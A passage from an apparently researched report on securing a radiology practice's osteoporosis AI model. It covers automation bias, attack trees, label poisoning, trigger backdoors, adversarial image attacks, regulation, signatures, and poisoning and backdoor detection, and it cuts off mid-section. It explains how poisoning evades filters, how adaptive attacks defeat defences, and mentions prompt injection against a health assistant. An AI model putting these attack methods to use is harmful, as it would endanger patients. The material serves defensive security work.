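If these figures applied to osteoporosis, and an attacker falsely lowered the scores of 100 patients with the disease, radiologists would miss about 33 of them instead of 3. ENISA is right that the radiologist reduces the harm, because about two thirds of the patients would still get the correct diagnosis. But a threat model that assumed that radiologists read as accurately with the manipulated tool as without it would underestimate the missed cases by a factor of twelve. The estimate is rough because only four of the manipulated X-rays were used to test for missed disease, and they were chest X-rays rather than bone X-rays.

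Later work supports this finding. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. When the advice was right and the software marked the relevant area, the physicians were correct 92.8 per cent of the time. When the advice was wrong, they were correct 23.6 per cent of the time with a marked area and 26.1 per cent with a more general explanation. The practice should not rely on outlining the area to protect against wrong advice, because it reduced errors in Bernstein and colleagues' study but not in this one.

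Training doctors to use AI may not be enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues studied 44 doctors who had all taken a course on using AI. Doctors who got only sound advice from a language model scored 84.9 per cent on written cases, compared with 73.3 per cent for those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases.

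No real patient was at risk in any of these experiments, which may have made participants less careful. But the tools were wrong often enough to arouse suspicion. In a clinic, staff may trust a tool more after it has been right for months, and an attacker would benefit from that trust.

When a manufacturer leaves a risk for the user to manage, FDA guidance recommends considering it as a task in usability testing, to show that such users can manage it. This approach is also useful for claims like ENISA's. The practice could apply it by showing its own radiologists X-rays with known diagnoses and a few false scores.

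### Attack trees for a system with a language model

A language model adds more ways to cause the same injury, and scoring each threat alone doesn't show how an attacker might combine them. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) drew attack trees for the health assistant they had already modelled with STRIDE. The attacker's goal is at the top of the tree, and the branches are the ways to reach it. Some branches are alternatives (OR), while others need several conditions at once (AND).

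An attacker can poison the model only if they have access to the training data, the system is still retraining, and new data is weakly filtered. An earlier study by the same team left poisoning out of its analysis as the supplier's responsibility. This study assumes that the hospital adapts the model itself, so it includes poisoning.

Nagaraja and Bahsi give each risk a likelihood from 1 to 5, based on how much clinical knowledge and technical skill the easiest attack route requires, and multiply it by an impact from 1 to 5. They name three attacker goals (interfering with medical procedures, leaking records and disrupting access) but score only the first.

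| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Prompt injection accounts for the two highest scores. The paper rates its likelihood at 4 on the grounds that it takes no medical knowledge and only ordinary access. In the paper's attack tree, however, the attacker must first control a channel to the model, for example through a hijacked account, a leaked key or a malicious user. A patient who types a harmful instruction into their own session mainly endangers themselves. To harm someone else, an attacker has to reach that person's session or a source the assistant reads, which is harder.

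The impact scores are also open to argument. The paper gives corrupted medication advice an impact of 4, but one of its examples is an unsafe dose of a heart drug, and its scale reserves a 5 for life-threatening harm. An impact of 5 would raise the threat's overall score from 16 to 20, level with misdiagnosis. DREAD has the same weakness, although here a reader can see the reasoning and dispute a particular step.

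Scoring only the easiest route also leaves out the number of routes. If an attacker has five independent routes, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent.

The numbers are provisional because Nagaraja and Bahsi still plan to have clinicians and security specialists check their results. The trees are more useful than the numbers. At the radiology practice, the retraining schedule already meets one of the three conditions for poisoning and every radiologist who labels images meets a second, so checking the data is the only remaining barrier.

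### Ranking three threats to the osteoporosis system

The practice can now rank ransomware, mislabelled training data and an imperceptible change to an X-ray. The table rates exploitability instead of probability and takes its severity terms from the FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016). In that guidance, a "serious" injury needs professional medical treatment, and a "critical" one is permanent or life-threatening. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

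| | Ransomware | Mislabelled training data | Imperceptible image change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | High | Medium | Low |
| Likely worst injury | Serious: a late diagnosis | Critical: an untreated patient breaks a hip | Critical: an untreated patient breaks a hip |
| Patients affected | Everyone waiting for a result | Similar patients, until someone replaces the model | One for each altered image |
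| When staff notice | At once | Perhaps never | Perhaps never |
| Rank before controls | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rank after controls | 2 | 1 | 3 |

**Ransomware** ranks first because criminals constantly use it against healthcare and need no special knowledge of the practice. It would usually harm a patient with suspected osteoporosis only by delaying care, but the delay could last months, as it did for some of Synnovis's services. Tested backups and an agreement with another clinic would greatly reduce that harm.

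**Deliberately mislabelling data** requires an account and enough knowledge of radiology to choose plausible errors, so fewer people could do it. But it is hard to detect, and the practice cannot buy a product that prevents it, so it is the largest remaining risk once the practice has prepared for ransomware. Checking labels would also catch some honest mistakes.

**An imperceptible image change** ranks last because an attacker who can make one can usually falsify the score more simply. It would rank higher if the practice started accepting images from outside or an insurer started relying on the score.

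The order also depends on who ranks the threats and what the tool does. A company that sold this model to hundreds of hospitals should put mislabelled data first from the start, because one poisoned model would reach all of them. For a stroke-triage tool, ransomware would stay first even after controls are in place.

### What US law requires, and what the FDA recommends

A company that wanted to sell the osteoporosis tool in the United States would have to meet section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in effect since March 2023. The section covers "cyber devices": devices with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA reads "can connect" broadly, so a USB port is enough. The company has to:

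- submit a plan for finding, fixing and disclosing vulnerabilities after the product goes on sale;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and issue updates;
- provide a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

A vulnerability's ranking affects how soon the law requires the company to fix it. The company must fix known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular, justified schedule, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. These updates are part of a broader legal duty, and failing to meet that duty is a prohibited act.

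A second set of binding rules, the Quality Management System Regulation, took effect on 2 February 2026. It adopts the international standard ISO 13485, so it requires a documented process for managing risk and validating the software.

Neither set of rules tells a company to use STRIDE. The threat model itself belongs to the FDA's recommendations, and the guidance explains that "should" in it means a suggestion. In practice a company without a threat model would have to show some other way that it had found and controlled the risks. The FDA recommends that the threat model:

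- explains why the company chose its method;
- states its assumptions, such as that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages;
- covers the supply chain, maintenance, updates and disposal as well as normal use.

The FDA also suggests at least four "views" of the system, each with a diagram and an explanation: the whole system, the path by which updates arrive, the main uses that an attack could make unsafe, and attacks that could harm several patients at once. The view of multi-patient attacks matters most for a diagnostic model, because every patient depends on the same model file. The company should also say, with the test results, who did the testing and how independent they were of the developers. If an outside firm did the testing, the FDA wants the firm's original report.

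The guidance applies to AI devices but handles retraining poorly. Its examples of changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity include an algorithm change that does not alter the architecture, software structure or connectivity. Retraining fits that description, even though it is how poisoned labels get into a model. A manufacturer would be wise to treat each retraining as a security change.

The FDA addresses AI more directly in a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, released on 6 January 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The draft lists data poisoning, evasion and model theft among the threats to consider. It does not appear to be final yet. The FDA has put it on its "B-list" of final guidance, for topics it means to publish if resources allow. MedTech Dive reports that Michelle Tarver, head of the FDA's device centre, said the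 centre plans to finalise it.

Unlike that draft, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final. Such a plan describes changes to a model in advance, so that the manufacturer does not need a new application for each one. A plan that includes retraining is a natural place to say how the manufacturer will check new labels.

AAMI has also published CR515:2025, a consensus report on cybersecurity for devices that use machine learning. It is specialist advice that companies must follow only if a contract or regulator requires it.

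### European rules

ENISA's radiology practice is in Europe, where the Medical Device Regulation applies. Annex I requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including information security, and to protect devices as far as possible against unauthorised access that could stop them working as intended. A clinic that builds a device only for its own patients can avoid many of the regulation's other duties under certain conditions, but it must still comply with Annex I. The radiology practice therefore has to meet these security requirements even though it doesn't sell a device.

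Article 15 of the EU's AI Act goes further by naming the attacks that high-risk systems need measures against, where appropriate: data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The practice would create such a loop if it retrained the model on diagnoses that the model's score had influenced. Article 14 requires that a system's overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, although the experiments above suggest that awareness alone offers limited protection.

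Article 15's general duty of resilience concerns "unauthorised third parties", so it leaves out a radiologist who is allowed to label images, as does STRIDE-AI's definition of integrity. The specific duty on data poisoning omits those words, so a careful manufacturer should read it as covering insiders.

These duties are not yet in force for medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product law, such as medical devices. A device is high-risk on this route only if an outside body has to assess it, so a clinic with a model for its own use may fall outside Article 15 and should take legal advice.

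| Document | Status | Main demand on security |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B (US) | Duty | Vulnerability plan, secure processes, updates, list of components |
| Quality Management System Regulation (US) | Duty | Documented risk management and validated software |
| Cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 (US) | Recommendation | Threat model, separate security risk assessment, four views, test reports |
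| Draft on AI-enabled software, January 2025 (US) | Draft recommendation | Attention to attacks on data and models |
| CR515:2025 | Specialist advice | Security of machine learning in devices |
| Medical Device Regulation, Annex I (EU) | Duty | State-of-the-art development and protection against unauthorised access |
| AI Act, Article 15 (EU) | Duty for high-risk devices from 2 August 2028 | Measures against poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks |

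### From a threat to the risk that remains

The FDA recommends that a reviewer be able to trace each threat through the risk assessment to the tests. It also recommends that the company state its conclusion about residual risk, the risk that remains after the controls are in place. The table traces the threat of mislabelled data in this way, using an invented control and test result.

| Step | Record |
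|---|---|
| Threat | Someone with a radiologist's account changes "osteoporosis" labels to "normal" |
| Harm | The model gives similar patients low scores, a radiologist accepts one, and an untreated patient breaks a hip |
| Rating before controls | Medium exploitability, critical severity |
| Control | A second radiologist labels a random fifth of the X-rays without seeing the first label |
| Test | A colleague plants false labels in a copy of the database, and the second radiologist catches three quarters of those in the sample |
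| Residual risk | An attacker who changes five labels has a 44 per cent chance that nobody catches any of them |

The last figure follows from the two before it. Each false label has a 20% chance of being sampled and, if sampled, a 75% chance of being discovered, so it goes undetected with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.75, or 0.85. The probability that all five go undetected is 0.85⁵, or about 0.44.

The practice might decide that 44 per cent is too high, because even five false labels could matter for a small group of patients. If the second radiologist checked half of the X-rays, the figure would fall to about 10 per cent. If that took too much time, the practice could check every label for the small groups and a fifth of the rest, then record why it accepts the remaining risk and who made the decision.

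## How are the origin and integrity of data and models checked, and do the checks work?

The radiology practice can check an X-ray, a label or a model in two ways. It can check the item's provenance, the verifiable record of where it came from and what has happened to it since, and it can examine the content for signs of falsification. Provenance checks use cryptography and are rarely wrong, but they can't establish whether an X-ray or diagnosis was right to begin with. Content checks are meant to establish that, but they are wrong more often.

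### Which device sent the image?

A DICOM device's AE title, the short name it uses to identify itself, is poor evidence of where an image came from. Yaben and colleagues point out that these names travel unencrypted and are easy to copy. If the server has no other access control, an intruder can use an ordinary DICOM storage command to add forged images.

A certificate is better evidence. It is a file, signed by an authority the practice trusts, that links a device's name to a public key. The scanner holds the matching private key and proves this each time it connects, without revealing the key. ENISA recommends authenticating every request between devices, especially those between the scanner and the workstation.

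This check identifies the private key rather than the scanner itself, so it fails if someone copies the key. Certificates also expire and need regular replacement. Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020), in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, found no widely accepted standard for automating replacement in an imaging network. If an expired certificate stopped the scanner from sending X-rays, staff might be tempted to switch the check off.

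### Hashes and signatures on images

Checking the device does not protect an image once it is in storage. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) recommends computing a hash of each file when it is first stored and regularly checking the file against it. This is mainly meant to catch accidental damage, such as corruption from a failing disk. To detect tampering, the medical practice has to store the hashes separately from the images, because an attacker who can change both an image and its hash can make them match.

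A digital signature lets the workstation detect changes to an image. The scanner computes the hash *H*(*x*) of the image *x* and signs it with its private key to produce a signature *s*. The workstation recomputes the hash and uses the scanner's public key to check that *s* matches it. If someone has changed a pixel, the hash is different and the check fails. An intruder cannot make a valid signature for the changed image without the private key.

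*Deepfake Media Forensics* compares signatures with software that judges from a picture's content whether it is fake. The software makes errors in both directions, whereas a genuine signature always passes and forging one is computationally infeasible. That is true of the mathematics, but an attacker has ways around it:

| What happens | Result of the signature check |
|---|---|
| Someone alters the X-ray after the scanner signs it | Fails |
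| Malware alters the X-ray before the scanner signs it | Passes |
| Someone sends a healthy patient's signed X-ray under another patient's name | Passes, unless the signature also covers the patient's identity |
| Someone sends the same patient's old X-ray again | Passes, unless the workstation also checks the date and the image's unique identifier |
| Someone removes the signature | Nothing to check |
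| A radiologist enters a false diagnosis for a signed X-ray | Passes |

A signature shows that data have not changed since someone with the private key signed them, but not that the data were true.

### How far hospitals use DICOM signatures

Since 2001, the DICOM standard has let devices store digital signatures inside the image file. The creator signature shows that the pixels have not changed since the device made the image (DICOM, 2024). The authorisation signature shows that they are the same pixels a technician or physician saw when approving the image (DICOM, 2026). This could help a practice that has to prove in court which X-ray the radiologist looked at.

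Both signatures are optional. Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* that the standard does not require manufacturers to build in its security features or hospitals to use them. When they scanned the internet in October 2025, 94.4 per cent of the exposed healthcare services they found did not support encryption. Exposed services are probably less secure than most, so the figure does not describe hospitals in general.

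In 2020, Eichelberg and colleagues wrote that very few imaging devices could sign images. Hospitals had little reason to ask for signatures because most of their other devices did not support them, and without that demand manufacturers had little reason to add them. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images*, an expert also blames manufacturers for not implementing DICOM's security features. There seems to be no more recent figure for how many devices can sign images, so the practice should check before it buys one. Manufacturers are supposed to list the signatures a product supports in its DICOM conformance statement, or write "N/A" if it supports none.

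If the scanner cannot sign, a small computer next to it can sign each image on its way out. The image is then unprotected only on the short cable between the two. The practice also has to make three decisions about how it uses signatures:

- **Missing signatures.** If the practice accepts both signed and unsigned images, an attacker can alter an X-ray and delete its signature. The workstation should therefore reject unsigned images or at least show a warning.
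- **The hash function.** DICOM still allows MD5, although researchers can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. The practice should require SHA-256, a stronger function that the standard also allows.
- **Expiry.** A signature is usually trustworthy for only a few years. For X-rays that may matter in a later court case, the practice can have an outside service add a signed timestamp and renew it before it expires.

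Another option is a watermark, a faint pattern hidden in the pixels. Eichelberg and colleagues say watermarks are harder to remove than signatures but usually degrade the image. A model could also learn to recognise the watermark instead of the disease.

*VeriOrigin* (2026) presents a watermark that shows where someone has altered an image and allows the original to be recovered exactly. On a set of MRI images, it marked the altered area less accurately than an earlier method, scoring 0.715 compared with 0.750 on a scale where 1 is an exact match. Such a tool could show a radiologist where to look, but it would not replace a digital signature.

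### Signed data with false labels

Mauri and Damiani's solar power system shows how false training data can pass a signature check. Data loggers at the power stations collect measurements and sign them. The energy company later labels the measurements on its own platform, then sends them to the system that trains the model.

Mauri and Damiani consider two ways to tamper with these data. An attacker could add invented measurements, but these would lack a valid signature, so the analyst can rule out this threat. An attacker could also flip the labels on genuine measurements. The signature check would still pass, because the loggers signed the measurements before the labels existed.

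The osteoporosis system would have the same gap if only the scanner signed its data. The labelling program could close it by signing each label together with the image's hash, the radiologist's account and the time. Anyone who later changed "osteoporosis" to "normal" in the database would then invalidate the signature. A malicious radiologist's false label would still get a valid signature, but the radiologist would find it harder to deny entering it.

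A record of who labelled what also lets the practice compare radiologists. Suppose it randomly assigns 400 X-rays to each radiologist, and half of all X-rays show osteoporosis. By chance alone, each radiologist's share of "osteoporosis" labels would typically differ from 50 per cent by about 2.5 percentage points. A radiologist who changed 20 "osteoporosis" labels to "normal" would be about 5 points low, which is worth investigating but doesn't prove tampering. Changing five labels would make too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

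The practice also needs a record of each version of the dataset, such as a list of every image's hash, its label, and whether it is for training or testing. The data scientists sign the list and note which version they used for each model. Before retraining, they compare the new list with the old one, and someone has to explain every change to an old label. If a model turns out to be poisoned, they can go back to an earlier version. The comparison cannot reveal labels that were already false in the first version.

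### Signed models and bills of materials

After the data scientists approve a model, they can sign its file, and the model server can refuse to load any file without a valid signature. This protects against an intruder who swaps the file in the registry, but not against a backdoor that was already in the model when they signed it.

If the practice keeps the private key where the retraining job can use it to sign models automatically, an intruder who controls that job can get a malicious model signed. It is safer for a person to test the model and then sign it on a separate machine. The server should also check the version number, because an old model with a known weakness still has a valid signature.

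US law requires a software bill of materials for medical "cyber devices". A possible counterpart for AI would also list the pre-trained network, the datasets, the training code and their versions. If the publisher of the pre-trained network announced that an intruder had altered one release, the practice could use this list to find out within minutes whether it had used that release and which of its models came from it.

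The list does not detect poisoning, and it is only as accurate as the supplier makes it. The practice can pick a few components at random and compare their versions on the server with those on the list. It should also look for software on the server that isn't on the list.

### Second readings of a sample

A second radiologist can look for false labels by reading some of the X-rays again without seeing the first label. Let *r* be the share of poisoned cases, *d* the probability that the second radiologist recognises one, and *n* the number of random readings. The probability of finding at least one poisoned case is:

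*P* = 1 − (1 − *r* · *d*)*ⁿ*

If 1 per cent of cases are poisoned and the radiologist recognises every poisoned case they read, reading 300 cases drawn at random gives a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. If 0.1 per cent are poisoned, the chance is only 26 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent would take about 3,000 readings. The formula assumes a large dataset. In a set of 2,000 X-rays, the chances with 300 readings are slightly higher (96 and 28 per cent) because the radiologist never draws the same X-ray twice.

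Radiologists do not recognise every fake X-ray. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mixed 320 real chest X-rays with 1,280 fakes from two general-purpose image generators. Four radiologists, with 4 to 20 years of experience, judged whether each image was real. They identified 45.0 per cent of the fakes and wrongly called 7.6 per cent of the real images fake.

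The radiologists identified 34.0 per cent of the fake images when the generator started from a real X-ray of a healthy person, and 56.1 per cent when it started from only a written description. They often disagreed about which images were fake, so a second reader might miss different ones.

*Probability that 300 random readings find at least one poisoned case*

| Share of poisoned cases | Reader recognises all of them | Reader recognises 45% |
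|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 13% |

If 1 per cent of the images were poisoned, the sample would be expected to contain three. A reader with the error rates in Wang and colleagues' study would find one or two of them and raise about 23 false alarms. These rates apply to invented images, and false labels on genuine X-rays may be easier or harder to recognise. A label check will also turn up honest disagreements, so the practice has to decide in advance how many would trigger a full review to find any remaining false labels.

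### Filters for poisoned images

Software can check the whole dataset instead of a sample. ENISA recommends removing data that deviate too far from normal, and repeating the check just before training in case someone has changed the stored data. An X-ray with a false label would pass this check if the image itself looked ordinary. The check could also remove genuine records of unusual patients, such as young men with osteoporosis, whose data the model most needs to learn from.

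Other filters compare the numbers that one of the trained network's later layers produces for each image in a class. Images with a backdoor trigger often produce different numbers from genuine members of the class, because the network classifies them by the trigger. *Activation clustering* splits each class into two groups and flags the smaller one if it is small enough. *Spectral signatures* finds the direction in which the numbers vary most and gives a high score to images that lie far out along it.

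In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Suresh Tamang tested both methods on chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. He added a white square to some training images, changed their labels and trained each model five times. The table shows how often the backdoor worked and the share of poisoned images that clustering flagged.

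| Images | Poisoned share of the training data | Attack success (%) | Poisoned images flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 98.9 | 99.6 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 91.7 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.5 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 97.2 | 0.0 |

Clustering raised no false alarms among 4,708 unpoisoned chest X-rays in any of the five runs. It also raised none on unpoisoned photographs in three runs, but it flagged 3.0 and 3.5 per cent of them in the other two, and Tamang could not explain why.

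The failure in the last row probably occurs because the filter ignores the smaller group if it makes up more than 35 per cent of its class. If a class holds a share *q* of the dataset and the attacker moves a further share *p* into it, the poisoned share of the class is *p*/(*q* + *p*). Each CIFAR-10 class holds a tenth of the images, so moving another tenth into the target class leaves half of that class poisoned. At the radiology practice, each of the two classes holds half of the images, so an attacker would have to poison about 27 per cent of the dataset to exceed the 35 per cent limit.

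That is reassuring about this one weakness, but spectral signatures also did little better than chance on the same photographs, for unknown reasons. Flagging an image only when both methods agreed did not help either. In one test on chest X-rays, it cut the share of poisoned images caught from 100 to 61.7 per cent without reducing false alarms, because there were none.

The X-rays in this test were only 28 pixels wide, and the trigger was a plain white square. Tamang did not test attacks designed to pass the filters, such as the earlier attack on skin, kidney and endoscopy images that hid its trigger in the images' frequencies. His results are good evidence that the filters work against a crude backdoor, but they are weak evidence that the filters would stop a careful attacker.

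*TraceGuard* (2026), a wider comparison, shows how much the type of attack matters. It tested filters for multimodal data, such as images with text, on 19 poisoned datasets. Three existing filters caught on average 46.9, 36.5 and 7.4 per cent of the poisoned examples. The paper's own filter caught at least 90 per cent in every dataset, but an independent team should confirm that result.

### Searching a trained model

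The practice has no access to the training data for its pre-trained network, so it has to look for a backdoor in the network itself. It can, for example, search for a small change that pushes almost any image into the same class. A backdoor makes such a change unusually easy to find.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested an existing search method and an improved version on CIFAR-10 models with four kinds of backdoor. When the attacker had poisoned 10 per cent of the training data, the existing method detected 66 to 98 per cent of the backdoors, depending on the kind, and the improved version detected 88 to 100 per cent. Detection rates were generally lower when the attacker had poisoned less of the data.

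The results may not apply to the osteoporosis model. Many such searches compare the classes and look for one that is unusually easy to reach, and the osteoporosis model has only two classes, compared with ten in CIFAR-10.

ENISA recommends a different test, called STRIP. The practice lays other images over an X-ray, one at a time, and records the model's answers. With an ordinary X-ray, the answer should change depending on the second image. If the X-ray contains a trigger, the model may keep answering "normal". STRIP measures the variation as entropy, which for two classes is:

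entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

*p* is the share of "normal" answers. The entropy is 1 if 50 of 100 answers are "normal" and about 0.08 if 99 are, which is low enough for the test to flag the X-ray. An X-ray with very clear signs of disease might also get the same answer every time and cause a false alarm. ENISA does not give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for STRIP, so the practice would have to measure both on its own images.

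Influence methods work backwards from a suspicious result to the training images behind it. Suppose the practice trains only the network's last layer, and *h* is the list of numbers that this layer receives for an image. One training step on image *i* changes the score of patient *t* by approximately:

−*η* · (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*) · (*hᵢ* · *hₜ*)

Here *η* is the step size, *pᵢ* is the model's probability for the training image, and *yᵢ* is its label (1 for "osteoporosis" and 0 for "normal"). The product *hᵢ* · *hₜ* is large when the network represents the two images similarly. If a diseased X-ray has a false "normal" label, *pᵢ* − *yᵢ* is positive, so training on it lowers the scores of patients with similar X-rays.

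After a missed diagnosis, the data scientists can rank the training images by how much they lowered that patient's score, and a radiologist can re-read the top 50. This is much more efficient than re-reading a random sample, but it requires a known mistake. To trace a backdoor this way, the practice would first have to find an X-ray that contains the trigger. Some of the top 50 will be correctly labelled X-rays of healthy bone that happens to look diseased.

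### Testing the checks with planted faults

The practice can test its checks by planting faults in a copy of the system. Each test also needs harmless cases, because a check that rejects everything would catch every planted fault.

| Fault to plant | Check that should catch it | Harmless case that should pass |
|---|---|---|
| A test computer uses the scanner's name but has no valid certificate | Device identity | The scanner after a routine certificate renewal |
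| An X-ray with one altered pixel, and another with no signature | Image signature | An unaltered signed X-ray |
| An old signed X-ray, sent again as new | Date and unique identifier | A genuine second X-ray of the same patient |
| A label changed directly in the database | Label signature | A correction that a radiologist makes in the labelling program |
| False labels entered through a radiologist's account | Second reading | Correct labels on difficult X-rays |
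| Training images with a trigger and false labels | Poisoning filter | Rare but genuine cases, and X-rays with ordinary side markers |
| An unsigned model file, and an old signed one | Model signature and version number | A newly approved model |

For each check, the tester reports the share of planted faults the check caught and the share of harmless cases it flagged. The cryptographic checks should catch every fault, so a single miss means something is wrong with the setup. The others will miss some, and a small test can make them look better than they are. If a second radiologist catches all 20 planted labels, the true detection rate could still be as low as 86 per cent, because a radiologist with that rate would catch all 20 about one time in 20.

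False alarms also create work for staff. If a filter flagged 3 per cent of genuine images, a radiologist would have to re-read 60 X-rays in a dataset of 2,000, which is manageable. In a dataset of a million, the filter would flag 30,000, and staff would probably start to ignore it.

The people who run the checks should not know which records are false or how many there are. Some planted faults should be subtle, such as false labels on borderline X-rays, because a real attacker would choose those. The tester should keep a list of every planted record and afterwards delete the copy of the data containing them, so that no false data ends up in the next training set.

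## How is adversarial testing done, and what does it prove?

Planted faults test the checks around the model. To test the model itself, the practice can ask a tester to attack it and record how often the attacks succeed. A successful attack proves a weakness, but a failed one may only mean that the tester chose a poor attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does.

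### A test plan for the osteoporosis model

The tester works on a copy of the system, using X-rays that have known diagnoses and were not in the model's training data. The tester begins the plan by stating what the attacker knows, can access and may change, because the results apply only under those conditions.

| Attacker | Knows | Can reach | May change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with malware on the scanner | The public network that the practice downloaded | The X-ray before the model receives it | Every pixel, by up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 grey levels out of 255 |
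| Someone with a radiologist's account | The scores that the model returns | The patient's details; a limited number of queries | Age, sex and BMI, within plausible values |
| Insider with a copy of the model | All the weights and every defence | The X-ray before the model receives it | Pixels, as above; or a patch of a fixed size |

*CoRPA* (2025), a paper on attacks against chest X-ray models, says an attacker is very unlikely to know a diagnostic model's internal details. The practice should still test an insider's attack, because its own data scientists know those details and ENISA warns that secrecy alone is not enough protection.

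The tester begins with random noise, which should barely affect the model's performance. The tester then applies the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, followed by attacks that use only the model's output scores. AutoAttack, a widely used benchmark, combines three attacks that use gradients with one that does not. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) mentions criticism that AutoAttack is sensitive to image resolution and changes images enough to be easily detected. The tester should therefore inspect the altered X-rays as well as the numerical results.

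For each attack, the tester measures sensitivity (the share of patients with osteoporosis the model flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it does not flag). Both depend on the practice's threshold for flagging a patient. If an attack lowers the predicted probability for a patient with osteoporosis from 0.65 to 0.45, the model misses the patient at a threshold of 0.5 but still flags them at 0.4. This practice prefers false alarms to missed cases, so its threshold is probably low. An attacker would then find it easier to push a healthy patient over the threshold than to pull a clearly diseased one under it.

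*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes that researchers still mainly report the share of attacks that succeed. That figure alone does not show whether the errors are missed cases or false alarms. The result also depends on which images the tester counts. The fairest method is to include every test X-ray, even those the model gets wrong without an attack, and to count an X-ray as safe only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in the plan.

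The tester then repeats the measurements for each type of scanner and each group of patients, because an average can hide a serious weakness.

*Illustration: invented results for 200 patients with osteoporosis, with changes of up to two grey levels*

| Scanner | Flagged without an attack | Flagged under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model | 145 of 160 (91%) | 112 of 160 (70%) |
| Older model | 35 of 40 (88%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
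| Both | 180 of 200 (90%) | 124 of 200 (62%) |

The practice should run the whole plan again after each retraining, and whenever the image software, the threshold or a scanner changes. The tester has to calculate new adversarial examples each time. Examples made for the old model may fail on the new one simply because the weights are different, even if the new model is just as easy to attack.

### Why weak tests mislead

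Most attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can look strong only because it hides the gradient. Suppose the practice's software rounds every pixel to one of a few grey levels before the model sees the X-ray. Most tiny changes then have no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction. Altered X-rays that fool the model still exist, but a test that relies on the gradient does not find them.

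Athalye and colleagues call this problem obfuscated gradients. They examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted in 2018, and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. To get past a step such as rounding, they ran the image through the real step but calculated the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. For defences that change the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random changes:

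∇ₓ E[*f*(*t*(*x*))] ≈ (1/*n*) · Σ ∇ₓ *f*(*tᵢ*(*x*))

Here *f* is the model, *t* is the random change and *t*₁ to *tₙ* are *n* examples of it. The average gives a direction that works under most of the random changes, so the attacker does not need to know which one the defence will use.

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. By 2020 developers tested almost every new defence this way, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still defeated all thirteen that they examined. The developers had often reused an attack on an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the developers' and usually targeted the one or two components on which the defence depended. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. A standard set of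 attacks is therefore only a starting point, and a medical practice that has added a defence needs a person to study it.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a test may be too weak:

- An attack with one step works better than an attack with many.
- An attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- Some attacks fail even when the attacker may change the image without limit.
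- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Allowing larger changes does not make the attack more successful.

With no limit on changes to the image, for example, the tester could replace a diseased X-ray with a healthy one, so an attack that still fails is a bad attack. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that the five signs do not cover every case, so a test that shows none of them may still be too weak.

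### Defences for medical models in 2025 and 2026

Recent medical defences show the same pattern. In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) tested six defences for tokenizers, which turn an image into a sequence of codes for another model to use. They used chest X-rays and photographs of retinas and skin, and measured the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random diseased image higher than a random healthy one.

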